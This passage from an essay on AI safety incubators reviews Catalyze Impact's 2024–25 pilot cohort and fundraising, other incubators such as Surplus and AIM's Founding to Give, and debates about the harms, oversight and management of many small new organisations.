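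More than 200 people applied for the pilot, which ran from November 2024 to February 2025. Catalyze Impact introduced the eleven organisations that took part as follows:

| Organisation | Planned work | Founders listed | Funding sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Modelling threats from AI and testing safeguards | 2 | $400,000 |
| Unnamed start-up | Tools that automate safety research | 1 | $400,000 |
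| TamperSec | Enclosures that detect tampering with AI hardware | 1 | up to $2 million |
| Netholabs | Brain recordings from mice, as a step towards emulating brains | 3 | not stated |
| More Light | Protecting whistleblowers at AI companies | 1 | $700,000 |
| Lyra Research | Safety research by AI agents | 1 | $100,000 |
| Luthien | Turning research on AI control into usable products | 1 | $500,000 |
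| Live Theory | Research methods that adapt to context | 1 | $100,000–500,000 |
| Anchor Research | Testing AI agents that run for days or weeks | 1 | $50,000–200,000 |
| Aintelope | Safety mechanisms modelled on animal and human behaviour | 2 | $475,000 |
| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowships for staff at AI companies | 2 | $264,000 |

A main purpose of the programme was to find people a co-founder, but seven of the eleven projects listed only one founder. Two of those seven founders, Ronak Mehta of Lyra and Jacques Thibodeau of the unnamed start-up, soon founded Coordinal Research together. It also automates safety research, and Mehta credited the programme's matching. At least one other project changed direction. A co-founder of the AI Leadership Collective later described her work as AI safety communications and said it had seed funding.

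Catalyze Impact connects its founders with two groups of backers, according to its *AI Safety Seed Funding Network*. One is for donors who can give at least $15,000 a year, and the other is for investors with at least $20,000. The donors see three to six proposals a round and can let an expert choose for them. Catalyze expected a typical nonprofit to need $50,000 to $300,000 from the donors. In its 2025 results, it highlighted Luthien, which had raised nearly $190,000 through the donor group; Coordinal, with $110,000; and Wiser Human, with $15,000, less than 4% of what it had sought.

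The proposal's target was for at least 30% of the organisations, or four of the eleven, to raise more than $1 million each within a year. None of the three highlighted organisations came close with the circle's money alone, but they may have raised more elsewhere, and Catalyze reported these sums only months after the programme ended. In September 2025, Catalyze Impact (2025) described the organisations as still active. It was too soon to know how many would last, and too soon for a comparison with Charity Entrepreneurship's closure rate, which covers two years.

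By then Catalyze was giving a different reason for its existence. Its 2023 proposal had emphasised a shortage of jobs for researchers, but its 2025 recruitment notice says that funding exists and that the key bottleneck is founders. That is almost the reverse of what Savoie had concluded about charities the year before. Both could be right, since the two fields have different donors. But the pilot's uneven fundraising and more than 200 applicants don't obviously support Catalyze's claim, unless most of the applicants were unsuitable. Catalyze planned to run several programmes a year from 2026, each aimed at particular gaps in the field.

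Charity Entrepreneurship's model depends on knowing what works before anyone starts. A researcher can compare 240 ideas in global health because other people have already run trials and counted deaths. AI safety has little comparable evidence. Catalyze's founders mostly arrived with their own ideas, which donors had to judge from the founders' reputations and experts' opinions. Suitable founders are harder to find in AI safety because they have to supply a research direction as well as run an organisation, while Charity Entrepreneurship asks only that they can run one.

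It also makes success harder to recognise. Catalyze's targets were money raised, papers at leading conferences, lasting partnerships and satisfied participants. An organisation could meet all of them without making AI any safer. If Luthien's product works, it may prevent an AI system from causing a disaster, but nobody can count prevented disasters the way a hospital counts surviving babies.

### Investors and specialists

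Other incubators have narrower aims or different terms. Halcyon Futures is both a nonprofit and a venture capital fund, so it can make grants and investments. It also helps start new projects. Seldon Lab, which appears in the directory *Founder Toolkit*, runs a 12-week programme in San Francisco for very young companies in AI safety and assurance. Talos Network is testing an incubator for organisations that work on AI policy in Europe, where it thinks there are few such organisations.

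Manifund and Mox, a shared office in San Francisco, ran their first Surplus programme there from 27 July to 16 October 2026. Manifund's *Surplus* describes it as an incubator for software start-ups that create public good, especially those building tools that help people reason and coordinate. The programme planned for about ten founders, with two weeks for ideas and co-founder matching and ten weeks for building. Each start-up gets $100,000 in exchange for future shares, at a price that values the company at no more than $2 million, so the investors should get at least 5% before later funding rounds dilute their stake. Manifund would consider a grant for a committed nonprofit but promised to "try to argue you out of this". The programme's organiser wrote in Manifund's *Find funding, fast* that he had raised $1.5 million for the first batch.

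Surplus started just as AIM was ending its work with for-profit start-ups. AIM's Founding to Give programme had backed start-ups whose founders pledged to give effective charities half of whatever they made from selling the company. Baas and T.K. (2026) explained in *AIM's Founding to Give Program* that AIM stopped after two cohorts because the best versions of the idea would need different staff and contacts from its nonprofit work. It did not stop for lack of applicants. Over 3,000 people applied, and the 38 it selected launched 24 companies.

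### Would they have started anyway?

Founding to Give also produced rare data on what an incubator adds. Before the programme, the median participant estimated a chance of about 65–75% that they would found something within three years without it. If that applies roughly to all 24 companies, only six to eight of them would not have been founded otherwise. Direct costs were about £260,000 a cohort, so AIM spent around £22,000 per company launched, but £60,000 to £90,000 per additional company. The estimate of additional companies relies on participants' guesses about themselves, and the programme may have improved the companies that would have existed anyway. It had a clearer effect on donations, since participants said they would otherwise have given about 10% of the proceeds, and the pledge raised that to 50%.

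Catalyze's participants said that the programme had either made their organisation possible or sped it up by an average of 11 months. Mehta could not imagine Coordinal existing without it. TamperSec's founder had already been working full-time since September 2024, two months before the pilot began, and had support from three other programmes and funders. Both cases count equally in a total of eleven organisations. Speeding up an organisation by 11 months is different from creating one, though it may be very valuable to someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

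Incubators may also use founders' time badly. In its own proposal, Catalyze saw a medium risk that its programme would take talented people away from better work. This matters because AI safety is short of experienced researchers, and Mehta, Thibodeau and Luthien's founder had all trained at MATS and might have joined an existing team. Kagel says AIM accounts conservatively for what a charity's staff could otherwise have done. Savoie once guessed that one more founder of the kind AIM accepts was worth about as much as $1 million a year in donations to its young charities. Nobody has offered a similar estimate for AI safety.

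The most useful comparison would be with people who only just missed a place. An incubator could follow them for a few years and see how many founded something anyway, how it did, and what the rest achieved in ordinary jobs. AIM is well placed to do this because it has thousands of applicants and a scoring system. One known example of a near miss is Alexandra Bos, who was in roughly the top 3% of more than 1,000 applicants to Charity Entrepreneurship the year before she started Catalyze.

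## What could go wrong with many small new organisations?

An incubator can create an organisation that wouldn't otherwise have existed and still do no good, because the organisation could be useless or harmful. A commenter called Joe made this point about a proposed AI safety incubator. Joe agreed that a great world would have many more AI safety organisations, but said only that starting many of them would "maybe" improve this world, and that a programme to encourage them would "maybe" do so too.

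### Projects that do harm

People who want more founders often suggest copying Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley programme that backed Dropbox and Airbnb when they were new. Its investors can afford many failures because each one loses them only their stake, and one success can pay for all the rest. But a safety project might do harm beyond losing its funders' money, by publishing dangerous information or campaigning so clumsily that politicians stop listening.

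The team behind the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project advised against a Y Combinator for longtermism, partly because it thought the possible harm could equal or exceed the possible good. The team also noted that there were only hundreds of potential longtermist founders, compared with tens of thousands in technology, and fewer than 20 existing start-ups to choose from. Its other reason was that longtermist ideas tend to come from research and forecasting, whereas a technology company can test its product on customers.

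An1lam, who had objected to the project's standard for founders, replied that Y Combinator's pool of founders was smaller when it began, and that such a programme can enlarge the pool. Funders should ask whether their whole portfolio has positive expected value instead of refusing every project that could do harm.

Suppose, using invented figures, that ten projects cost 1 unit each and that each has a 10% chance of doing 30 units of good. The expected good is 30, for a cost of 10. If each project also has a 2% chance of doing 30 units of harm, the expected harm is 6, which leaves a net expected benefit of 14. If the chance of harm is 10%, there is a net expected loss of 10. An1lam's rule is right, but a funder can't apply it without estimating how likely and how large the harm is, and there are no good data on either.

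Jade Leung, one of the project's leaders, accepted much of this. She would support a risky project with a high expected value if the founder had thought about the risks and found reasonable ways to reduce them. But she worried more about founders thinking too little about harm than too much.

This disagreement came up again in 2025, when Ryan Kidd called for more risk-tolerant founders. A commenter, Cleo, replied that AI safety founders should be risk-averse, because their work has unlimited downside as well as unlimited upside. Kidd thought it was fairly hard for a start-up to do serious net harm, since so much of the economy is already pushing AI forward. His clearest exceptions were a new company building frontier models and a "toxic advocacy org".

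That is a good answer to the worry that a small organisation will speed up AI, but a weaker one where the organisation influences people's careers. Someone who helped with recruitment workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, recalled that the participant most obviously affected had seemed uninterested in AI safety, and a few months later left another job to help make OpenAI's systems more capable. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

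Kidd's exception for frontier companies is also large. The critic who saw the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic as the central examples of AI safety founders also held the leading AI companies centrally responsible for the danger.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful people with good motives can launch harmful projects too often. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered several groups that could each launch the same project without the others' consent. If the project is harmful, it goes ahead as soon as one group misjudges it. If each of *N* groups independently has a probability *p* of making that mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For ten groups with a 10% chance each, that is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. By the same calculation, ten founders are much more likely than one to produce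 a success.

In the paper's model, each group's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each group has a 16% chance of thinking the project is good. The chance that at least one group launches it is then about 50% with four groups and 82% with ten. This can happen even if no group is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic group can launch the project on its own.

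Bostrom and colleagues proposed that groups share what they know, take a vote, or act only when their own estimate of a project's value clears a higher bar. In their model of four groups, the best bar is 1 instead of 0. Raising it to 1 cuts the chance that someone launches the harmful project from 50% to about 9%, while a good project with a true value of +1 still has a 94% chance of going ahead.

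The curse applies only when several groups are deciding whether to do the same dangerous thing, so ten groups studying ten different questions don't face it. The 65% figure also assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. Most nonprofit founders need a funder's approval as well, and if a single funder has its own independent 10% chance of misjudging the project, the overall risk falls to 6.5%. Founders who are rich, or who can try one funder after another, avoid much of this check, and the Longtermist Entrepreneurship team worried about them most.

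*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people are wrong to think the unilateralist's curse afflicts all agents. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, citing the original paper's concession that history might not have gone better if everyone had conformed. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues replied that people may remember the mavericks who were right and forget the others. They also accepted that the curse can do some good where people are already too deferential. If EA is as deferential as Joey Savoie thinks, it may have room for more people who act alone, at least on projects that someone can stop.

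### Nobody to correct a mistake

A nonprofit doing useless research can continue for years if its funder likes it, whereas a company that makes something useless usually runs out of customers. One commenter on Kidd's post thought that AI safety nonprofits get their feedback mainly from funders, AI companies and the Bay Area's sense of who is impressive, which the AI companies largely shape. The commenter was sceptical of people who set out to lead large numbers of researchers, and contrasted them with "reluctant founders", who start a team because they see work that they can't do alone.

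The critic who had brought up OpenAI and Anthropic drew a similar conclusion in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. The critic argued that founders need to understand the problem well before they start, because no market will correct a bad strategy, and that they should write publicly to develop and demonstrate that understanding. The critic expected young people who were simply told to found something to end up selling training environments to the big AI companies. These are simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards, and the critic guessed that making them mostly does harm.

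Kidd knew of only two such firms that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, against about 150 organisations that promote safety. That is just over 1%, but Kidd was counting from memory, and two firms that supply the leading companies could have more influence than dozens of small nonprofits. The critic also said that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such firms would appear within one or two years. Another commenter disputed that the work is harmful at all, arguing that training environments can teach models to lie less and take fewer dangerous liberties.

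Investors give founders some feedback, but they may reward whatever looks good to them. Supporters of safety start-ups reply that nonprofits and governments also have people to please, and that founders should look for investors who care about the long term. Looking for such investors is sensible, but founders still have to judge for themselves whether their work makes AI safer.

### Inexperience and weak management

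A founder has no senior colleague to ask which problem to work on, and may not find out for years whether they chose well. One commenter therefore recommended getting some experience in the field before founding, and could think of almost no AI safety organisation that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Another reader asked whether Apollo Research had such a co-founder when it began.

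Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, acknowledged in his 2023 post that organisations are hard to build and carry many risks. But he thought the field couldn't wait for ideal founders, and that people could learn much of what they needed on the job. He thought a new team could spend about a year repeating or extending other people's research, and develop its own ideas as it gained skill. Joe objected that this leaves out time to think about the problem afresh, which is how neglected approaches start.

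Learning on the job is riskier when the founder is also learning to be an employer. In *Downsides of Small Organizations in EA*, Gooen (2023) argued that small organisations seldom have good managers, legal advice or human resources staff. Their boards are usually volunteers whom the team chose and nobody supervises. Staff who want to try different work or escape a bad boss have to resign and apply elsewhere, which can take months. Gooen ran a two-person organisation and had spent months on tasks such as hiring accountants. He wrote the piece quickly and told readers to take it with "a big grain of salt".

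In a reply to his post, Joel Tan, who worked at another small organisation, said that founders and early staff work far harder because the organisation feels like their own. Angelina Li spent ten minutes looking through a list of EA organisations for ones that could merge, and found it harder than she expected to think of any. Another reader, Jason, feared that mergers would concentrate power.

Gooen had also questioned whether start-ups are more efficient than large companies. By his figures, Apple's value rose from $30 billion to $2.7 trillion between 2005 and 2023, while all of Y Combinator's companies together reached $600 billion. Ben West replied that percentage growth is the better measure. Apple grew about 90-fold, while Airbnb grew about 46,000-fold from Y Combinator's initial valuation of $1.8 million. Airbnb is one of the most successful start-ups, so its growth is weak evidence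 about a typical one, but West had also found that Y Combinator's companies as a group grew much faster than the large American companies in the S&P 500.

Joel McGuire quoted a 2023 paper by Akcigit and Goldschlag, which found that inventors hired by established firms earned 12.6% more than those hired by young firms, but their innovative output fell by 6 to 11%. Gooen suspected that large firms' inventions might matter more because more people use them. None of this evidence comes from charities, and it is more about organisations' output than about how they treat their staff.

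Nonlinear's treatment of its staff led to a long public dispute. The organisation was small and had a small incubator. Its three core members were a couple and the brother of one of them. In *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, Ben Pace (2023) reported that two staff who travelled and lived with them were not legally employed, received about $1,000 a month and feared retaliation if they spoke out. He also reported that Nonlinear did very little accounting. He had spent 100 to 200 hours investigating, and warned that much of his information came from looking for negative reports.

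In a long rebuttal published in December 2023, Nonlinear said that the complaints came from two of its 21 employees, that one of the two had a written contract, and that the $1,000 was a stipend on top of travel and living costs, in a package worth about $70,000. It also denied isolating them, saying they could invite friends and family and often did. In *Effective Aspersions*, TracingWoodgrains (2023) criticised Pace's methods, comparing them to those of a newspaper setting out to dig up everything bad about EA.

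Many of the facts are still disputed, but both sides say that the employer paid employees a small amount of cash and covered most of their living costs, and that employees shared a home with their bosses for long periods. Employees in that position have to take any complaint to the people they live with. An independent manager or an active board could have heard both sides much earlier.

A single disputed case can't show how common such problems are, and large organisations have scandals too. There seem to be no systematic data on how well small EA or AI safety organisations treat their staff. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* describes a census that estimated the headcount and spending of every AI safety organisation its researchers could find in 2026. The census should show how many are small, but not how well their founders run them.

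### Duplication and dilution

A new organisation does the most good where nobody else is working, but funders and advisers find familiar work easier to judge. One commenter feared that Kidd's advice to join an incubator, circulate a pitch and ask for feedback would lead people to start "the 5th evals company or the 4th interp lab". (Evals companies test AI models for dangerous abilities, and interp labs study models' inner workings.) Joe similarly predicted that if incubators make every kind of organisation a little easier to start, founders will still choose the easiest kinds.

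But some duplication is useful. Li thought that organisations with similar aims often compete more productively than two teams within one organisation. Coefficient Giving's team leader wanted more specialised auditors, so a fifth evaluations company could be welcome if it tested something the other four did not.

Rapid growth could also dilute a field, lowering its standards or causing its members to lose sight of its purpose. If nobody leaves, a field that grows 1.25-fold a year has about 20% of its members in their first year. At Hobbhahn's preferred pace of 3.16-fold, the share is 68%, so most people would be learning the field's ideas from other newcomers. Kidd thought that selective grants and training programmes could keep standards high, and that a larger field would achieve more even if the average researcher was weaker. The critic replied that people whom the field attracts and then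 rejects learn to look like good candidates and press for lower standards, as has happened at elite universities.

They then argued about MATS itself. Kidd wrote that its bar had risen with every programme for four years. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). It also accepted all the mentors who applied in 2022, but 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. Kidd added that participants' ratings from mentors, coding test scores and later jobs had all improved.

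The critic thought the typical participant had got worse, and claimed that by the end of a recent programme half the participants "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk". On this view, the falling acceptance rate is a sign of the problem, because it means more people are applying for the career benefits. Kidd disputed the claim about half the participants and said he had never meant the acceptance rate to settle the argument alone.

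An acceptance rate can't settle this question, because it depends on who applies. If a programme has 30 places and its 90 applicants include 30 dedicated safety enthusiasts, it can fill every place with enthusiasts at an acceptance rate of 33%. If 700 people apply three years later and only ten are long-standing enthusiasts, the rate falls to 4.3%, but at least 20 of the 30 places must go to newcomers, who may well be better programmers.

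A participant in both the fourth and eighth programmes supported parts of each account. The later group had fewer very weak participants but also fewer outstanding ones. Most of its members were very concerned about existential risk, though some seemed never to have thought much about it. Participants' technical skill has probably risen while their familiarity with the arguments about AI risk has fallen. That may be a reasonable trade-off for a programme that supplies researchers to existing teams, but it is a worse one for a programme that also hopes to produce founders, who must choose their own direction.

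### The cost to the people who try

Raising the status of founders makes founding more attractive but no more likely to succeed, so more people will try it and most of them will fail. A former start-up founder who moved to Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, had seen start-ups "eat up and spit out dozens of people". This person had attended events that celebrated failure, but the events featured only people who had later succeeded, and nobody there celebrated a third failed attempt or the breakdown and money troubles that followed.

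Encouragement can make failure hurt more. If friends say that money is easy to get and the funder then sends a rejection without reasons, the applicant may conclude that they are the problem. People with children to support, or with health insurance that depends on their job, also have much more to lose. To help with this, Charity Entrepreneurship gives career advice and introductions to participants who don't end up founding anything, and can sometimes extend their stipends.

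### Safeguards and their costs

The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project's funders preferred short grants and frequent reviews, which can limit the damage a project does. Testing dangerous steps on a small scale first can also limit damage, and it made some funders more willing to take risks. But Joe pointed out that a team with six months of money can't spend six months exploring, because it soon has to show results or close. He thought two years was a more realistic minimum. Short grants also make it hard to offer staff secure jobs. A sensible compromise would be to pay people for longer but review risky actions more often.

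Pairing a newcomer with an experienced co-founder should reduce bad judgements, but existing teams most want to keep their experienced people. Specialists can also vet ideas first, as Charity Entrepreneurship's staff do. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship team wanted separate incubators for fields such as AI safety, each with staff who knew the field and would judge the ideas themselves.

To address weak management, Gooen recommended fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity gives a new project legal status as part of the charity and handles tasks such as payroll and accounts. His own organisation had joined Rethink Priorities on these terms and he considered it "a solid win", though Rethink Priorities had limited room for others. A sponsor's problems can also affect the projects it sponsors. After FTX collapsed, the problems at Effective Ventures, which sponsored several EA projects,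 affected all of them, including those with no connection to FTX. Gooen also suggested that large organisations let teams try out ideas internally and become independent only if they do well.

Finally, founders need to be ready to shut down their organisations. *More Centralisation* suggests that small organisations may shut down with less internal politics, but notes that their staff then lose their jobs, whereas a larger employer might move them to another project. Gooen thought this made small organisations reluctant to close. Funders politely tell them to try elsewhere, and they spend months applying while their staff gradually leave. The charity Evidence Action handled closure better with No Lean Season, a programme that helped poor Bangladeshis travel for seasonal work. Its staff knew what result would count as success, measured it, and ended the programme when it fell short. Few AI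 safety projects can measure their results so clearly, but funders and founders could still agree at the start on what would make a project stop, and funders could set aside a few months' pay for the staff in case it does.
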